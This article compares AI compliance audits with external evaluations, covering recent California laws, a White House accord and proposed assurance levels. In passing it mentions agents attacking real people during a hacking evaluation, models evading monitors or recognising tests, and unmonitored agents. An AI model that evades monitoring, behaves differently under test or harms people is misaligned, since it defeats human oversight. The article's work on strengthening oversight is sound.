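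In September 2026 California passed two more laws about the people who do assessments. One of them, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", and explicitly does not require any developer to hire one, according to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the law as a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments, which makes it sound considerably stronger than it is.

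To be designated, an assessor would have to show expertise in both measuring the risks of AI systems and auditing controls. An organisation with both could do an external evaluation and a compliance audit together. The law gives developers a modest reason to have an audit to a recognised standard, because a court can consider the audit if someone sues over harm from the developer's model, though it would not settle the case. This could lead to more audits, but it also gives developers a reason to prefer an assessor likely to report favourably.

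AB 1405 is stricter, and applies to anyone who audits the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without joining a public register. Registered auditors cannot assess controls that they designed themselves. Each report must state what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence, and auditors must keep their supporting documents for ten years. The client receives the report, but AB 1405 doesn't require the client to publish anything.

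An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit, but the legislature weakened this protection. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. Someone who used to work for the client in the area under audit must still wait a year before auditing it. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for moves in both directions, because an auditor who hopes to work for the client later has a reason to be lenient.

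It is unclear whether AB 1405 will affect technical evaluators such as METR. Measuring a model's time horizon does not look like an audit of internal controls. Testing whether a developer's monitors work as promised in its framework might count as one, since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. An evaluator planning such work in California after 2028 would benefit from legal advice on whether to register.

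### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page accord on 29 September 2026. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team and then an independent outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and have a board committee oversee the results. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the document includes no penalties, sets no technical standards for the tests and assigns no agency to supervise compliance.

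The companies that signed the accord promised to have their controls audited, but the accord so far has no criteria for the audit. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies later agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could use the month between the two deadlines to prepare, but one that helped write the standards would later be checking controls it had helped to shape.

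The accord and the later timetable also seem to give these outsiders different jobs. Under the accord, they assess whether a company's controls and monitoring operate as intended, which is auditors' work. In the timetable, as Reuters quotes it, the outside auditor will "monitor model safety", which sounds more like an evaluator's job and would need people who can test models. A company could satisfy either description by hiring a firm that is good at only that kind of work.

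The board committees aim to hold their first reviews by the end of January. Because the accord does not call for publication, the public may learn only that a review took place. A committee that received a damaging report could delay a launch or replace a manager. The arrangement could therefore do some good in a well-run company, but it offers little protection if the board does not want to know about problems.

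Federal policy could still change. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that in June the president ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, and that a new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October. In Congress, two legislators from different parties have circulated a draft "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license the organisations that audit large developers. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal regime in place of compliance with its own if the federal regime requires equivalent independent audits.

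### Who checks the auditors

If developers choose and pay their auditors, someone needs to catch lenient auditors. Audit firms have been among the first to ask for this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the lack of such a check a giant loophole in the accord. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so rules that favoured accredited firms would bring it business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by an auditor, argues that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers have a commercial interest, but the problem they describe is real, because a careful audit costs more and a developer that only needs a signed report has little reason to pay for it.

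Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation, with standards subject to government approval. They model it on the board that has supervised the auditors of US public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Such a body could also write the standards that the Illinois law presupposes.

California's register is the closest thing to this in current law. Anyone will be able to report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the state can investigate the auditor and remove them from it. If the auditor is an accountant in good standing, their licensing board will investigate instead. The register will cover only audits of compliance with California law. It opens a year after Illinois starts to require audits, and the Illinois act has no register of auditors or procedure for disqualifying them.

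## What each kind of assessment finds and misses

Closer supervision of auditors would catch careless ones, but it would not help with a danger missing from the criteria, because even a careful auditor has no reason to look for it. An external evaluator might find that danger but overlook a promise the company broke months earlier. The table compares typical cases, though some assessments combine an audit with an evaluation.

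| | External evaluation | Compliance audit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could this system, or this company's use of AI, cause serious harm? | Did the organisation meet its written requirements? |
| Criteria | The evaluator chooses tests and thresholds, and may change them during the work | A law, a standard or the company's own policy fixes them beforehand |
| Evidence | Test results, transcripts, incidents, developer assurances | Records, logs, interviews, samples of past work |
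| Access | Whatever the developer agrees to | Whatever the criteria cover, sometimes with a legal right to see it |
| Time | Two weeks to several months, often just before a launch | Looks back over a set period, often a year |
| Repeatability | Limited, because results change with scaffold, wording and scoring | Better, because another auditor can apply the same criteria to the same records |
| Who pays | Donors, governments or the developer | Usually the organisation under audit |
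| Form of report | An argued conclusion with caveats | An opinion on conformity and a list of departures |
| After a bad finding | The developer usually decides what to do | Correction, loss of a certificate, or a lawsuit where the law allows one |

### Purpose, depth and reporting

People usually want a compliance audit because they have to rely on a company they can't inspect. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports Miles Brundage's view that insurers, investors and large corporate customers could push AI companies into audits. An insurer comparing six developers needs answers to the same questions from all six. But a safety team deciding whether to release a model probably knows whether it ran the tests it promised, and would like to know what those tests missed.

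Depth is harder to compare. An auditor may go through a year of alert logs without ever running the model, while an evaluator may read thousands of the model's transcripts without learning whether anyone at the company reads the alerts. Both can be right about what they examined and wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and describe four ways to make it:

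- **Portfolio blindness:** the assessor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one, such as an internal tool with wider permissions than the public product.
- **Configuration drift:** the company changes a filter, a tool or the model's standing instructions, so the system in use no longer matches the one the assessor examined.
- **Safe parts, unsafe whole:** a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm inside a scaffold that lets it take many actions in a row.
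- **Mismatched security:** the company protects its public product well but leaves the model's weights exposed, and a thief could run the stolen model without any safeguards.

Even very deep access has gaps. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR's team at Anthropic has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The last exclusion may matter because METR relied on information about architecture for one of the most reassuring findings in its spring pilot.

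Evaluators learn less from interviewing staff who are afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three employees OpenAI recently fired believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. One of them wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said the three had violated its policies on sensitive information. Whoever is right, staff will probably tell evaluators less soon after such a dispute.

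An auditor gives up detail to reach a conclusion that outsiders can use. "Complied, except for one untested model" is quick to read and means much the same from one company to the next. An evaluator's conclusion may not fit that form. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's February risk report but found that the report did not adequately support it. A single pass or fail would have hidden either the weak evidence or the low risk.

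Readers can check a reasoned report only if they can see the evidence. METR stated that, except where its spring pilot report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to the report's conclusions, so readers can examine the pilot's reasoning fairly well. But they have to take much of METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic on trust because of the company's redactions.

Both kinds of report cover a past period. METR's pilot covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published its findings nine weeks after it ended. An auditor who reports on a whole calendar year may describe a failure that happened eleven months earlier.

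### An invented case

This example uses a fictional developer and invented numbers. The developer's safety policy commits the company to running 40 autonomy tests before each release and monitoring every AI agent working inside the company. If a model passes 24 or more of the tests, the company must add safeguards before releasing it. In October, the company hires an auditor to check whether it followed the policy over the past twelve months, and gives a research evaluator API access to its newest model for three weeks.

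The auditor finds complete test records for all three models released during the year. The newest model passed 18 of the 40 tests, the settings matched the company's written procedure, and the head of safety signed off on the result before launch. The auditor concludes that the company kept its promise to test.

She then counts the entries in the monitoring log for each day of the year and finds none for 21 days in March. Computing bills show that the company's agents were running throughout. An engineer explains that a software update had disconnected the monitor and nobody had noticed. She reports a major non-conformity. If she had checked only 25 random days, she would have had about a 22% chance of missing the gap.

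The evaluator finds that the newest model ran out of tokens in 21 of the 22 tests it failed. The company had set the token limit two years earlier, for a model that wrote much less before acting. When the evaluator raises the limit, the newest model passes 39 of the 40 tests, far above the threshold for extra safeguards. The longest test takes a skilled person only four hours, so the tests also can't show how much more the model could do. The evaluator concludes that the tests no longer measure this model's abilities.

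Neither the auditor nor the evaluator would have found what the other did. The auditor saw that the token limit matched the written procedure, but no criterion required her to judge whether the limit was still sensible. The evaluator could have tested the model all month without learning that a monitor had been off in March.

The two findings are more worrying together. If an early version of the newest model was already working inside the company in March, nobody was monitoring an agent that was more capable than the company believed. Someone at the company, perhaps on its board, would have to read both reports to check whether this happened, because the auditor doesn't know how capable the agents were and the evaluator doesn't know which models the company was using in March.

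The company could then add a criterion, such as requiring staff to rerun the tests with a higher token limit whenever more than a tenth of failed attempts run out of tokens. Next year's auditor could check this from the records without knowing much about AI. An evaluator is most useful for finding such a fault the first time, after which an auditor can make sure it doesn't come back.

### Why fixed criteria are worth having

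Fixed criteria can support a legal duty, because a court can much more easily decide whether a company ran the tests in its policy than whether its models would stay under control. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for protecting AI systems, argues that without agreed audit procedures, regulators cannot evaluate compliance and organisations cannot demonstrate it.

Criteria fixed in advance also protect the company. An assessor can't raise the standard after seeing the evidence, and the company can contest a finding by citing the criteria. A company has less protection in an open-ended investigation, which gives it a reason to refuse one.

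But companies work towards whatever an auditor measures. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that once a measure becomes a target, people optimise the measure and neglect what it was meant to track. They add that traditional standards take years to update, while AI capabilities can change within months. The invented developer followed a once-sensible procedure without trying to game its tests, and received a clean finding even though the tests were no longer informative.

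*AI Security Priorities* cites a possible compromise from nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved from compliance-based to risk-informed inspection, which directs inspectors' attention to what matters most for safety. AI auditors could do the same if they knew what matters most. Nuclear inspectors can draw on decades of experience with reactors, but no one has comparable experience with autonomous agents, so AI auditors would have to rely on evaluators' research.

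### What open inquiry adds, and what it depends on

An evaluator can follow up on something nobody expected. The UK AI Security Institute was measuring hacking ability when it discovered agents attacking real people. An auditor checking whether the institute had run its planned tests could have recorded 122 completed runs without investigating further.

This freedom makes the results hard to repeat. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that evaluations of an AI system's values can give very different results because of simple experimental design choices. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, says that sources of variation increase as evaluators move from a model to a whole system and then to several agents. METR could not settle on one time horizon for GPT-5.6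 Sol even with a single set of runs.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure evaluation results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Auditors have less of this problem because they make narrower claims. For example, an auditor who finds a missing log entry can conclude that the log is incomplete without generalising to other settings.

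Brundage and colleagues recommend preregistration, in which an evaluator records the questions, measurements and criteria for success before seeing any results. This makes it harder to adjust the analysis to suit a preferred answer. An evaluator can't preregister surprises like the institute's, but she can report them separately and say that she had not planned to look for them.

Open inquiry also depends on the developer's consent, which can come with conditions. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and had sought significant control over what those evaluators could publish. Anthropic has since been developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the upper two can publish without approval and publicly challenge any redactions. METR is in the highest tier, and SecureBio, which is reviewing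 Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, is in the lowest.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that combine the two approaches. Each audit would have an AI Assurance Level (AAL) indicating how much confidence readers can place in it. At higher levels, the auditor would take less on trust.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor can detect | Rough cost |
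|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, chain of thought, selected documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training and testing logs, incident records, interviews across the company | Carelessness, selective reporting of results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | $1 million or more |
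| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, with authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting, including major undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, even by a company with large resources | Several million dollars a year |

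At AAL-1, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company says, and the conclusion covers one system. An AAL-2 auditor draws mainly on evidence she has checked herself, but assumes that the areas she sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving her. At AAL-3, the auditor no longer takes most of this on trust. AAL-4 is for situations where even a small chance of deception would be unacceptable, such as checking that the United States and China were both keeping an agreement on AI safety.

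In the invented case, an AAL-2 auditor would probably find the gap in monitoring if she examined that area. She might still miss the faulty tests. One proposed method is to repeat some of the company's evaluations to confirm that staff ran them as described, but repeating these tests with the same token limit would again give about 18 passes out of 40. To find the fault, she would have to change the settings. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be free to decide how to bring out a model's abilities, and that freedom would matter more here than the extra access.

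In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 was then the highest level anyone had achieved, for example in METR's first review of an Anthropic sabotage report. Most other evaluators had only API access.

Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026, which was roughly right about access. METR's arrangement at Anthropic includes much of what AAL-2 requires, and because METR refuses fees, it also meets the AAL-3 condition that the money come from someone other than the company under audit. But AAL-3 also requires full access to every model, which Anthropic's restriction on architecture seems to rule out. OpenAI gives its evaluators narrower access than Anthropic does. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late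 2027 if significant investment began soon, but current practice makes the date for AAL-3 look optimistic.

### Cost, staff and premature standards

Brundage and colleagues say their cost estimates are very uncertain. They hope that automation will make audits cheaper, but accept that auditors may spend the savings on more computing power as the risks grow. A $5 million audit would cost the smallest company covered by the Illinois law about 1% of its annual revenue, and OpenAI or Anthropic a far smaller share. The time of senior staff and the risk of leaking trade secrets are probably better reasons for a company to hesitate than the fee.

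Deciding who should pay for assessments is harder than deciding how much to pay. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that small assessors can easily become dependent on the companies they assess. It points to Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865. An inspector funded by a whole industry has less to fear from any one company. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit. That deadline has nearly arrived, and the Illinois law still lets developers choose and pay their auditors.

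The shortage of staff is harder to solve. Kahn writes that few people understand both AI and governance, and that the companies they would audit often hire them away with lucrative offers. Brundage proposes building "dream teams" from audit firms, security testers, AI safety nonprofits and universities. That would help with the mix of skills, but it wouldn't create many more people who can tell whether an autonomy test still works. Jacob Krell, in Global Security Mag, contrasts METR's six people at Anthropic with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. Ordinary auditors could take over some of the work, such as checking logs and records, so that the few specialists could spend their time on the tests themselves.

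Some researchers think it is too early to write standards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls AI auditing "developing but still immature". Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that premature regulation, or even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress. But he also thinks mature research could easily take decades, so he suggests that companies adopt rough practices early and keep improving them, as they do with their products. Critics could ask how often a company revises its practices and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed, instead of complaining that the first version lacks rigour.

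This answers the objection to early voluntary standards better than the objection to early laws, because a company can revise its own testing policy quickly, while a legislature may take years to correct a bad test written into a statute. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditing to have lasting, general goals and flexible methods. However, flexibility also lets a company shop around for an auditor with convenient methods.

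Standards for reports are a sensible place to start. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that evaluators document the version of the system, its environment, the task, how they brought out the model's abilities, what counted as success, and the assumptions that connect the results to a risk. A rule requiring this would remain useful after today's tests became too easy. AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers matters such as who did the evaluation and what limits the company placed on access and publication. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard" that auditors can adapt to different situations.

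Before anyone makes a test compulsory, two qualified teams could apply it separately to the same evidence. If they often reached different conclusions, a company's result would depend too much on which team it hired. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often teams agree as a sign of audit quality. This would be a better guide to whether a standard is ready than the number of companies that have adopted it. Brundage and colleagues also warn against auditors producing many low-grade audits to meet unrealistic deadlines, which is a risk under the White House accord's tight timetable.

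### Which assessment to commission, and how to read the result

| Question | Suitable assessment | What a favourable report supports |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company keep its promises? | Compliance audit | It kept the promises the auditor checked, during the period covered. The promises may have been weak. |
| Do several companies meet the same minimum? | Compliance audits with shared criteria | They met that minimum. One may still be much riskier than another. |
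| Can this model carry out a dangerous task alone? | Capability evaluation | It probably could not, with the tools and budget the evaluator tried. |
| Will this model act against instructions? | Propensity test | It rarely did so in those scenarios. This is weak evidence if it recognised the test. |
| Could agents inside the company cause serious harm? | Company-level assessment | The risk was low at the time, if the company disclosed what mattered. |
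| Is the developer's own case for safety sound? | Review of its risk report | The argument holds for the evidence the reviewer saw. |
| Why did an agent do something harmful? | Incident inquiry with reruns and training records | The explanation fits the evidence available. Other incidents may have other causes. |
| Is the company hiding something important? | AAL-3 or AAL-4, once feasible | No current assessment can rule this out. |

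A customer or board that can afford only one assessment should choose based on what it already knows. If nobody can say whether the company follows its own procedures, an audit will probably find more and cost less. If the procedures work but were written for much less capable models, an evaluation is the better choice. A developer whose agents already do much of its work needs both, and someone to compare the findings.

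Bad findings also mean different things in audits and evaluations. If an auditor finds that monitoring was off for three weeks, that is good evidence that the company's controls failed, but it doesn't show that an agent did any harm during that time. An evaluator who shows that a model can evade a monitor has good evidence of a danger even if the company has kept every promise it made, and making sure the monitor stays on would not remove that danger.

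Readers often expect too much from a clean report. Brundage and colleagues note that in financial auditing, the public tends to believe an audit guarantees there was no fraud, while auditors claim much less. They propose that AI audit findings should lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true, such as when the company changes the model or its safeguards. Until auditors and evaluators adopt such a rule, readers have to check whether the company still uses the system the report describes.

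Readers should also look for anything the assessor asked to see but didn't get. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst about what it withheld. Readers of an evaluator's report can do the same, if the evaluator's contract with the developer allowed it to mention the refusal.
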